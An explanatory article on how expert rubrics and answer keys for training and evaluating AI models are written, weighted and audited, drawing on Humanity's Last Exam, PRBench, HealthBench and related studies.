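The best public evidence on wrong answer keys comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The questions have short or multiple-choice answers instead of rubrics, and their writers were mostly academics. But the organizers filtered the questions for difficulty. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 went on to human reviewers because the models failed to answer correctly.

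The rules made errors likely. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question with a wrong answer would pass the difficulty filter almost automatically. Reviewers had graduate degrees, but they didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

The research organization FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam after publication. About 29% had answers that published literature contradicted or showed to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

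The organizers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Phan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the number of reviewers. When one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, their figure rose to 25%. With several reviewers and a reply from the question's author, some objections were resolved, for instance because someone knew of a decades-old paper that supported the answer. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, even after an earlier audit had led them to remove or revise some questions. They also paid readers to report errors and announced a version they would keep correcting.

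The exam's physics questions seem to have a similar problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked closely at 99 of them and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers reported these to the organizers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as published, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation or the notation, so not all of the revised questions had wrong answer keys. After the corrections, models scored roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the whole exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of that gain could come from the method, since models helped to find suspect questions and sometimes proposed repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

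*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, comes closer than these audits to directly comparing hard questions with easier ones. Researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge answer keys without seeing how other models had responded, and a second reviewer then tried to defend every key it doubted. The objection to the key held up for 59 (63%) of the 94 questions that all twelve tested models got wrong according to the key and on which at least eight of them agreed on the same alternative. It held up for only 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed with each other.

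This is what the arithmetic predicts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a model did the auditing, and it may make the same mistakes as the other models. Some objections were also about ambiguous wording rather than a wrong answer key. The researchers have released the flagged questions so that clinicians can check them.

The same pattern suggests a cheap way to find wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and went back to the original exam whenever at most one model had matched the key. This check found two wrong keys, which were corrected. The remaining questions were truly difficult, depended on an image or referred to other questions that the model couldn't see. A data vendor could similarly ask a second expert to solve every task that all models fail, without showing them the key. This would cost more than a five-minute review, but the vendor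 would only need to do it for the tasks that pass the filter, which are the ones it sells.

No one has published a comparable audit of secret training tasks. The rates for Humanity's Last Exam may be too high for projects with careful reviewers and too low for projects where reviewers are rushed.

### Which occupations get tasks

Developers and vendors also decide whose work to turn into tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public benchmarks with O*NET's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. Mercor had a language model match each benchmark request to the work tasks it resembles, and counted a work task as covered if at least five requests matched it. By that measure, the benchmarks cover 924 work tasks, about 5% of the total, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with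 little or no coverage.

| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 |

Benchmarks are more likely to include tasks from occupations with a high total wage bill. Lawyers' work is well represented, for example, while the work of legal secretaries and court clerks barely appears, even though AI could affect those jobs to a similar extent.

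Mercor calls these results provisional, with good reason. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. The company limited the number of benchmarks per job family and left out those that leading models have largely solved. It also excluded tests in which a model only answers questions or gives advice, so the question about the feverish child would probably not count. The figure for working hours depends on another set of estimates from a language model.

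Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. It recruits experts and runs its own benchmarks, called APEX, so it could sell work to fill every gap on the map. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and other research supports the broad picture. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the research project whose matching method Mercor adapted, found that benchmarks for AI agents focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. In the same study, management accounted for 1.4% of benchmark tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although both fields are mostly digital, as The Decoder reported.

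Even when a benchmark covers an occupation, it may include only a few of that occupation's duties. GDPval's 220 public tasks involve 208 of 1,470 O*NET work tasks, or 14%. Cost is one reason for such gaps. *ORQA* (2026) describes expert-written tasks as expensive to extend to hundreds of occupations, and instead generates questions from authoritative occupational information. This is cheaper, but it tests knowledge of an occupation's reference material, which is quite different from the ability to do the job.

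These figures all describe public benchmarks. Developers' private training tasks may cover far more occupations, or may be even more concentrated on high-wage ones.

### One request, one answer

Most of these tasks are one-shot: the model receives a complete request, responds once and gets a score. Professional work seldom goes that way. A nurse who takes the parent's call asks whether the child is drinking, hears hesitation in the reply, asks again in a different way and changes the advice. In a one-shot task, a rubric can award ten points for asking about warning signs, but nobody answers the question, so the model could learn to ask good questions without learning what to do with the replies.

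One-shot tasks also miss the work that happens before and after the document is written. A lawyer may have to persuade a client that the contract they requested is the wrong solution, or deal with the other side's objections a month later. A model trained only on clear assignments gets little practice questioning an assignment or admitting halfway through that the plan has failed.

Still, there are practical reasons to start with such tasks. Every model receives the same material, so differences in score come from the answers and not from how a conversation developed. When a request is complete, a bad answer is also more clearly the model's fault. Reviewers can check the whole task in advance, and the expert can predict most of what a rubric needs to cover. An interactive task needs a person to play the client or a model to imitate one, and the imitation can introduce errors. Even the simpler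 format is slow to grade, as GDPval's experts needed more than an hour on average for each comparison.

Newer benchmarks relax some of these limits. The tasks in *DAYJOB* (2026) require finished work such as appeal letters, credit memos and audit workpapers, which the model has to put together from many kinds of records. In PhysicianBench, the model has to search the patient's record itself, and solving a task takes 27 actions on average. But the model can't examine or talk to the patient, and Liu and colleagues list collaboration with physicians and patients as future work.

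## Writing the criteria and setting their weights

Once the task is decided, the expert must turn an opinion about good work into statements that a grader model can mark as met or not met. A defense lawyer might say that a good strategy memo finds the strongest argument and builds the case around it, but a grader model needs something more specific, such as the name of a precedent the memo should cite and the number of points for citing it.

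*PRBench*, the law and finance benchmark, documents this step far more openly than developers do for their training rubrics. Scale AI recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, or about 18 per task. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. Some of the *PRBench* researchers also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, the training method described earlier, so training rubrics probably look much like these.

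### From a legal argument to a list

Each expert started with a question that professionals in the field would care about or that clients ask. In about 30% of cases, the expert developed it in a conversation of up to ten turns with a chatbot. The expert then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for the final reply. A second expert in the field reviewed and edited the work, and software checked the criteria against the project's writing rules.

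In one published example, a New Hampshire police officer searches a house without a warrant. The owner films the officer from the driveway, and prosecutors charge the owner with felony wiretapping because the video has sound. His lawyer asks for the best strategy before trial. The rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision, 7 for recognizing that a driveway is often in public view, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer present the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion. An answer loses points for bringing up *State v. Gerring*.

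The request was for the best strategy, but no criterion in this list covers which argument the defense should lead with. Another lawyer could tell roughly what the list's author had in mind, and the weights show which arguments the author considers most important. But a model can earn the same points by listing all the arguments in any order.

### What the six rules gain and exclude

PRBench's experts had to write criteria that were correct, non-overlapping, complete as a set, atomic (covering one thing each), objective and self-contained. These rules make grading more dependable, but each also makes some part of professional judgment harder to write down.

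The correctness rule keeps experts' mistakes out of the reward, but it probably also discourages experts from writing about questions their profession hasn't settled, where the best answer may be to explain the disagreement. PRBench partly makes up for this with criteria on handling uncertainty, which reward stating assumptions or asking for missing facts.

The rule against overlap prevents an answer from losing points twice for the same mistake. It is hard to follow, as the published finance example shows. A user asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. One criterion gives 10 points for naming four steps, including a collateral upgrade (swapping assets for safer ones that lenders accept more readily). Another gives 7 points for explaining what a collateral upgrade is. An answer that never mentions collateral upgrades loses 17 of the rubric's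 124 points. The author may have wanted that emphasis, but under the rule, emphasis should be expressed through a criterion's weight.

If the criteria must cover every aspect of a perfect answer, experts will write long lists, which reward answers that mention everything. Even an expert who writes 30 criteria can't anticipate every good idea, so a model earns nothing for a sound defense the expert never considered.

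Atomic criteria let an answer earn partial credit and show exactly where it went wrong, but they leave out how the parts fit together. An answer can give the right rule and the right facts in separate paragraphs without applying one to the other. PRBench's category of criteria for applying the law to the facts helps, but the expert has to foresee each connection and write it down.

Under the objectivity rule, most readers should agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. This excludes much of what a senior professional would notice first, such as whether the advice is proportionate or whether the client could follow it. An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that excluding such judgments can make training less effective. The researchers added one broad criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person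 asking. The trained model's score on physicians' separate criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.2. Some gain was likely, since the physicians' criteria check for much the same thing. But the broad criterion improved training even though the grader model applied it badly. When a different model reviewed a sample of the grader's "not met" verdicts on the untrained model's answers, it judged about half of them unwarranted.

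Finally, a self-contained criterion includes everything the grader model needs. Checking for *Glik v. Cunniffe* requires no knowledge of constitutional law, so a cheap model can do it. But the expert has to specify the acceptable answer in advance, so an answer that makes the same argument from another binding case doesn't get those 10 points.

### Six levels of importance

Before choosing a number, PRBench's experts placed each criterion in one of six levels.

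| Level | Weight | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it, the answer fails to address the request adequately |
| Important | +4 to +7 | It adds depth, accuracy or completeness, but an answer can be acceptable without it |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | It is an optional improvement |
| Slightly detrimental | -1 to -3 | It is a minor fault or an irrelevant tangent |
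| Detrimental | -4 to -7 | It is a significant error in an answer that remains generally valid |
| Critically detrimental | -8 to -10 | It makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

The researchers intended this order of decisions to make the weights more consistent. Two lawyers may never agree on whether a precedent deserves 8 points or 9, but they can probably agree on whether an answer without it fails. Experts still have plenty of freedom within a level, since weights of 4 and 7 both mean "important" even though 7 is almost twice 4. Legal experts used the extremes of the scale more often than finance experts did.

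Whether a rubric penalizes a fault or rewards its absence also affects the score. In the fever example, the physician subtracts 8 points for recommending an unnecessary emergency visit. If the rubric instead gave 8 points for not recommending one, the maximum would rise from 24 points to 32, and an empty reply would score 8/32, or 0.25, instead of 0. An answer whose only fault was sending the child to the emergency department needlessly would score 0.75 instead of 0.67. PRBench's researchers noticed this problem and had experts phrase every criterion as something present in the answer, whether good or bad.

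### Bundled criteria

A bundled criterion joins several requirements that could be scored separately. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 6 points. If the expert splits the criterion into three criteria worth 2 points each, the same answer gets 2. If the bundled criterion instead requires all three signs, splitting it raises the score of an answer that mentions two from 0 to 4.

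| Signs mentioned | "At least one of", 6 points | "All of", 6 points | Three criteria, 2 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Two | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Three | 6 | 6 | 6 |

PRBench's atomic rule forbids bundling several requirements into one criterion, but bundles are convenient and experts still write them. In the finance example, 6 of the 17 criteria require a certain number of items from a list. One gives 10 points for stating all four steps, so an answer that states only three gets none.

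Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much bundling several requirements into one criterion affects scores in medicine. They mainly used HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Many of these criteria use the phrases "at least one of the following" or "all of the following", so the researchers could find the bundles by their wording. They split each bundle into equally weighted parts, left the rest of the rubric alone and had the same grader model score the same answers again. If the grader had simply become stricter or more lenient, scores for both kinds of bundle would have moved in the same direction.

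In conversations with an "at least one of" bundle, splitting the bundle lowered the average score by 8.4 points out of 100 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote and graded the answers, and by 15.9 when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. But splitting "all of" bundles raised the score by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them. The effect on the whole benchmark was smaller because many conversations contain no bundle.

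The researchers then compared six models, using the same grader for all six in each comparison. Splitting every bundle lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another, but the ranking didn't change under either. When the researchers added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models only 0.3 points apart swapped places under one of the graders.

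Two other medical benchmarks gave different results. On LiveMedBench, which has 16,702 criteria, scores changed by less than one point. On MentalHealthBench, splitting the bundles raised most scores slightly, because 53% of its "at least one of" bundles are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. If an answer loses 6 points for making at least one of three mistakes, it loses only 2 for a single mistake after the penalty is split.

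The stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing a model, but less so for someone training one, because training compares several answers by the same model to the same task. If one answer mentions a single warning sign and another mentions all three, an "at least one of" criterion gives both the same points, so training on that criterion doesn't favor the more complete answer. Dixit and Hosseini didn't train a model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

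Splitting a criterion is not always an improvement either. If either of two medicines would bring down a fever, an answer that recommends one of them deserves full credit, but separate points would give more credit for recommending both. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physicians may have meant what they wrote, and that only clinicians can decide which scoring is better, but they still advise writing separate criteria. That is a sensible default when a criterion lists things a good answer should contain, but not when it lists acceptable alternatives.

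### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Bundling is one of nine faults in the taxonomy in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Experts developed the taxonomy by criticizing 85 rubrics over four rounds, without starting from a list of faults. GPT-5.2 grouped their comments into candidate categories, and the experts revised these until further rubrics produced no new ones. The examples below come from the paper or closely follow it.

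| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The verdict depends on the grader's taste | 10 points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader has to check a fact without a reference | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no list of the right totals |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | 10 points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
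| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the criteria cover only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | The criterion allows only one of several good methods | A program that reads a data file must use one particular software library |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same quality | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |
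| Hackable | Padding is enough to earn full marks | 5 points for ten pros and 5 for ten cons, with no check on relevance |
| Misaligned | The criterion rewards something nobody asked for | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the main one | A decision memo earns 5 points for the correct filename and 1 for the right recommendation |

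The first three faults make grading inconsistent, because two graders could reasonably reach different verdicts. The other six are harder to notice. Every grader might agree that the haiku lacks citations, so high agreement wouldn't show whether the criterion belongs in the rubric.

Experts can introduce several faults by following PRBench's rules too eagerly. To remove subjective language, an expert might replace "gives enough supporting evidence" with "gives at least five citations", which a model can satisfy with five irrelevant ones. To make a criterion self-contained, an expert might name a single acceptable method, which makes the criterion rigid.

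Language models could in principle look for these faults before a rubric is used in training, but so far they do it poorly. Dixit and Hosseini had five models inspect the criteria in HealthBench Professional, using an earlier version of the taxonomy with eight faults. The share of criteria that a model flagged as bundled ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%. For rubrics open to padding, the range was 1.6% to 41.9%. Average agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. Models agreed much better (0.74 to 0.88) on the ordinary grading task of deciding whether an answer met a criterion.

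A fault counts as more credible when at least three of the five models report it. By that standard, 55.9% of the criteria were misaligned or rigid, 20.6% were ungrounded, 16.4% were subjective and 11.3% were bundled. In addition, 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the request implied. Even these figures are doubtful, because on MentalHealthBench two models each flagged only about 6% of the criteria that explicitly use the "at least one of" or "all of" wording. No clinician labeled the faults, so it isn't clear whether the models missed real bundles or were right not to flag harmless ones.

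Aich and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by creating the faults themselves. They took 60 rubrics written by experts and had a language model, or in some cases a simple program, introduce one known fault at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 was then asked to name the fault, or answer "none" for an unchanged rubric, and was right 56.7% of the time. It recognized only 18% of the unchanged rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification.

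A simple statistical classifier did better, with 75.0% accuracy, using 17 measurements of each rubric, such as how relevant the criteria were to the task. But the comparison favored the classifier, because it received the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw only one version. A data vendor checking a new rubric has no clean original.

In the experiment, merging pairs of criteria also raised the average relevance score that the criteria received from automatic scoring, because each merged criterion touched on more of the task. If a vendor based experts' pay on such a score, the experts would have an incentive to merge criteria.

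### When less essential criteria carry more weight

Miscalibrated weighting is easy to overlook because each criterion can be perfectly sound. To look for it in real rubrics, Aich and colleagues used a method from 1975 that test designers apply to exam questions. A panel votes on whether each criterion is essential, and the votes become a number between -1 and 1:

$$\text{essentialness} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

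Here $N$ is the size of the panel and $n$ is the number of members who consider the criterion essential. With a panel of five, four votes give 0.6 and one vote gives -0.6. The researchers then checked whether criteria with more votes also had larger weights.

Of the 60 rubrics, 30 came from GDPval and 30 from Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks. The researchers could assess only 48, because in the other 12 every criterion received the same number of votes, leaving no ranking to compare with the weights. The average correlation between weights and votes was weak, at about 0.2. In 10 of the 48 it was negative, so the less essential criteria tended to carry more points.

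However, GPT-5.5 simulated all five experts on the panel from one-line profiles, such as a paramedic who reviews cardiac cases or a medical director of an ambulance service. The experts who wrote the rubrics know their occupations first-hand and may have been right where the simulated panel was wrong. Five votes also make a coarse scale, and a slightly negative correlation can easily arise by chance in a short rubric. The researchers repeated some of their other measurements with models from two other families and got similar results, but they did not repeat this count.

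The mismatch may also have good reasons. An expert may give few points to something essential because every model already does it, and many to something less essential that models often miss. That would make sense in training, where a criterion that every answer meets doesn't affect which answer scores higher. The finding is best treated as a reason to have a second human expert rank the criteria without seeing the weights, which would be inexpensive and could show whether the order is a mistake or deliberate.

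### Compensation between criteria

When the reward is a sum, an answer can miss an essential criterion and still earn most of the points, even if the weights are well ordered. In the fever example, an answer that does everything right except list the signs that need urgent care still scores 17/24, or 0.71. PRBench defines its "critically important" criteria as ones an adequate answer must meet, yet in the finance example, an answer that never defines the point at which the bank's liquidity would fail can still earn 114 of 124 points, or 92%.

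An answer loses less of its score for such an omission when the rubric is long. Aich and colleagues calculated the score of an answer that meets every criterion except the least heavily weighted of those the simulated panel considered essential. Across the 60 rubrics, that answer kept an average of 95% of the score. This isn't necessarily an error by the experts, because each criterion in a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria is worth only 5%.

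*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what a sum of points encourages by making small edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Adding the name of a relevant item, without any analysis of it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as the reward changed when an answer was reworded without changing its meaning. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion mentioned it.

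To fix the problem, the researchers tripled the weights of the critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalized unnecessary tests. After training, the model scored 25.3 on the physicians' separate criteria, compared with 26.0 under the original weights. The experiment tested only one small model and one set of changes, so different weights might have worked. But the result suggests that an expert can't solve the problem just by choosing the weights more carefully.

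Adding up the points can also hide which criteria an answer met. In the fever example, an answer that asks about warning signs and uses plain language earns 12 points, and so does one that lists the urgent signs and gives the right dose. Both get the same reward, although few physicians would consider them equally good.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method psychologists use to score exams. A statistical model estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of met and unmet criteria. With a small open model, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary training. However, it assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality, which is doubtful when one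 rewards thoroughness and another rewards brevity. The points the expert assigned also no longer determine the reward.

Another problem arises when one criterion makes sense only if another holds. A lawyer's memo might give the correct filing deadline for the wrong court, and an ordinary sum of the scores would still give the deadline full credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes recording such dependencies, so that a criterion earns less credit when an answer fails the one it depends on.

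### Required criteria and minimum scores

Instead of only adding up points, a rubric can make some criteria mandatory, so that an answer that fails any of them gets zero overall. A simpler rule sets a minimum total score. The table applies both rules to the fever example, with the list of urgent signs as the mandatory criterion and 0.6 as the minimum total.

| Answer | Added points | Urgent signs required | Total must reach 0.6 |
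|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion except the urgent signs | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Lists the urgent signs in plain language and does nothing else | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Meets every criterion and has no faults | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The thin answer falls short of the minimum total, but the answer with the dangerous omission still passes. A minimum total ensures general thoroughness, but only a required criterion ensures that an answer includes a specific piece of advice.

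*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines required criteria with added points. Its rubrics, which language models write for questions about images, label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise the points add up as usual, so extra detail raises the reward only for answers that avoid these failures. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed serious mistake similarly cancels the credit for everything the answer got right.

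The case for adding up points is strongest early in training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that most answers at that stage are imperfect, and that partial credit still ranks the bad, the partly right and the nearly complete. Summing points across many criteria also averages out the grader model's random errors, whereas a mandatory criterion magnifies them. If a rubric has five required criteria and the grader wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, even a perfect answer would get zero in about 23% of cases ($1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$).

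Mandatory requirements can make partial credit rare. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated banking tasks, failing any mandatory requirement reduces the score to zero. Of 1,600 attempts by four models, 812 scored zero, 658 earned full marks and 130 received partial credit. A developer could still train on many of these tasks, because a model often succeeded on some of its eight attempts at a task and failed on others. One task would be useless for training because all 32 attempts at it scored zero.

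The rule also gives very different failures the same score. In one attempt, a model transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. In five others, a model paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. All six attempts scored zero. A bank may well want exact amounts, but few bankers would consider these mistakes equally serious.

A compromise is to apply the all-or-nothing rule to groups of criteria, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did. The full method uses two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer also loses a group's points for a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' separate criteria. Allowing partial credit within each group worked almost as well, at 36.3, so the strict rule probably made little difference. Treating the whole rubric as one group scored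 36.9, but about two-thirds of the time every answer to a task got the same reward, and the model learned nothing in those cases.

None of these versions returned to the untrained model's 54.1, because the groups' scores are still added together and long answers are still rewarded. The harm from compensation also varies by type of task. The researchers found that training with ordinary added points made medical, scientific and conversational answers less appropriate but improved creative and professional writing, and they couldn't fully explain why.

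When one omission can cause serious harm, the best of these options seems to be a short list of required criteria, with points added for the rest. This depends on the expert choosing the list carefully. PRBench's finance example gives 10 points for naming all four steps. An answer that names only three loses 8% of its score if that criterion is an ordinary one, but it would get zero if a developer automatically made every "critically important" criterion mandatory.

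## Handling disagreement between experts

Two competent physicians can score the same answer about a feverish child differently for three reasons. They may disagree on whether a criterion, such as a requirement to use plain language, belongs in the rubric. They may both want the criterion, but one would give it 2 points and the other 8. Or they may agree on the criterion and its weight but disagree on whether the answer is plain enough.

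Agreement that a rubric's criteria are valid is weak evidence that experts will grade answers the same way. In *PRBench*, experts approved 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but when pairs of experts used the criteria to grade answers, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was only 0.589.

### Two rubrics for the same case

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians separately write a rubric for each of 823 medical cases. A grader model then used both rubrics to score the same ten AI-written notes from the patient's visit. Because the same model applied both rubrics and its scores barely changed when it repeated the scoring, nearly all the difference between the two sets of scores came from the rubrics' criteria and weights.

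The researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across seven versions of the system, the median tau was between 0.38 and 0.57. Ignoring ties, this means that two rubrics put roughly 70% to 80% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

Each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes, and the researchers accepted a rubric only if it consistently scored that clinician's best note above the worst. Two rubrics could pass this test and still rank other notes quite differently. Every rubric also had to include two standard criteria, and clinicians could start from a prefilled draft, so rubrics written from scratch might differ even more. However, agreement was lower for the later versions of the system, when most notes scored well and were harder to tell apart. Canvas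 Medical, which makes the system, funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

The study can't separate the choice of criteria from the choice of weights, but weights alone can matter a good deal. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) compared equal weights with weights a language model assigned by importance. Training with the unequal weights improved a small model's win rate on a general chat test by 40.87%, compared with 14.12% for equal weights. No expert chose these weights, and the paper warns that a language model may not know enough to rank criteria in healthcare. Still, two experts who agree on every criterion but weight them differently could apparently train noticeably different models.

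*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, notes that experts agree less often when the scale has finer labels. This supports PRBench's approach of choosing a level of importance before a number.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Inter-rater agreement is how often two people who judge the same thing reach the same verdict. Suppose two physicians each decide whether 100 answers meet a criterion:

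| | Physician B: met | Physician B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A: met | 70 | 11 | 81 |
| Physician A: not met | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

They agree 78 times out of 100, so their raw agreement is 78%. But each of them says "met" 81% of the time, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. By chance, both would say "met" in 0.81 × 0.81, or about 66% of cases, and both would say "not met" in 0.19 × 0.19, or about 4%. Before rounding, these add up to 69%. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the physicians did, as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

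$$\kappa = \frac{\text{raw agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.78 - 0.69}{1 - 0.69} \approx 0.29$$

Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. If the physicians had agreed on "met" 39 times and on "not met" 39 times, raw agreement would still be 78%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.56. A low kappa may therefore reflect mostly good answers rather than careless graders.

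Yazdani and colleagues' grader model gave lopsided verdicts, so they reported both kappa and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two physicians in the table, kappa is 0.29, but AC1 would be about 0.68. Because the same verdicts can give such different results, a data vendor should publish the full table of counts. Of the 30 answers that at least one physician failed, both failed only 8, a problem that isn't visible in the 78% agreement rate.

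### What divided the HealthBench physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. In each case, physicians marked whether a model's response to a health conversation met one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", this corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4, by a rough calculation.

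All the verdicts concern 34 criteria that HealthBench calls consensus criteria. The name suggests that physicians had already agreed these criteria were worth using, but they still disagreed in more than a fifth of cases about whether a response met them.

To find the source of the variation, the researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed some physicians to be stricter than others and some criteria to be harder to meet. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% remained unexplained.

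That last figure overstates how much the physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute it to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency, but their model has no term for the individual case, so the unexplained variance also includes differences between good and bad responses that the physicians agreed about. Judging by the disagreement rate, conflicting verdicts on the same case still make up roughly 60% of the total variance.

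The researchers also looked for anything that predicted whether physicians would disagree, and found little. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Wording that called for a value judgment had a detectable but very small effect. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

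How often physicians disagreed depended somewhat on the topic. They disagreed most about whether a response sought enough context (30.0% of cases) and about emergency referrals (25.8%), and least about how a response expressed uncertainty (19.2%). The question about the feverish child involves the two most disputed topics.

The most useful finding concerns missing information. Physicians in a separate process had labeled some of the conversations according to the kind of uncertainty they contained:

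| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while the lack of a settled medical answer made no detectable difference. The second result is surprising, but perhaps physicians easily agree that a response should admit the uncertainty.

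However, these labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't appear to adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying. Conversations that lack context are probably the ones where physicians have to judge whether the response asked for more context, which was already the most disputed topic. So filling in the missing facts might not remove the extra disagreement.

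The data have other limits. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two physician graders, so most disputes had no majority. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot be used to separate differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's own grading. The results come from only 34 criteria, some with identical wording, and may not hold for criteria that an expert writes for a single task.

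### Why a small physician effect doesn't make a panel representative

The 2.4% figure measures only whether some members of this panel were generally stricter than others, so it doesn't show that the choice of physicians hardly matters. Suppose every physician on a panel had trained in hospitals where staff consider any toddler with a high fever an emergency. They would all accept emergency referrals for these children, and the physician effect would be close to zero. Family doctors who would object wouldn't appear in the data. The study didn't compare its panel with physicians outside it, so it can't show whether the panel represents the profession.

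An average can also hide differences within the panel. A physician who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about vague wording looks typical overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas let their model account for physicians reading particular criteria differently, the share of variance due to the criterion fell by half. So about 8% of the total variance apparently came from how individual physicians interpreted the criteria, rather than from the criteria themselves.

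### Six remedies and what they discard

Suppose ten physicians judge Answer C from the earlier example. That answer asks about warning signs but sends the child to the emergency department. Six physicians think the visit is unnecessary and would apply the 8-point penalty, while four think it is reasonable. All ten agree on the verdicts for Answer D, which is accurate but doesn't ask about the warning signs.

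| Remedy | Reward for C | Reward for D | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context to the task | depends on the new facts | depends on the new facts | Practice with incomplete messages |
| Discuss until all agree | 0.46 or 0.79 | 0.58 | Independent first opinions |
| Take the majority verdict | 0.46 | 0.58 | The four dissenting verdicts |
| Keep only consensus criteria | 0.79 | 0.58 | Any penalty for needless visits |
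| Drop the task | none | none | The undisputed criteria as well |
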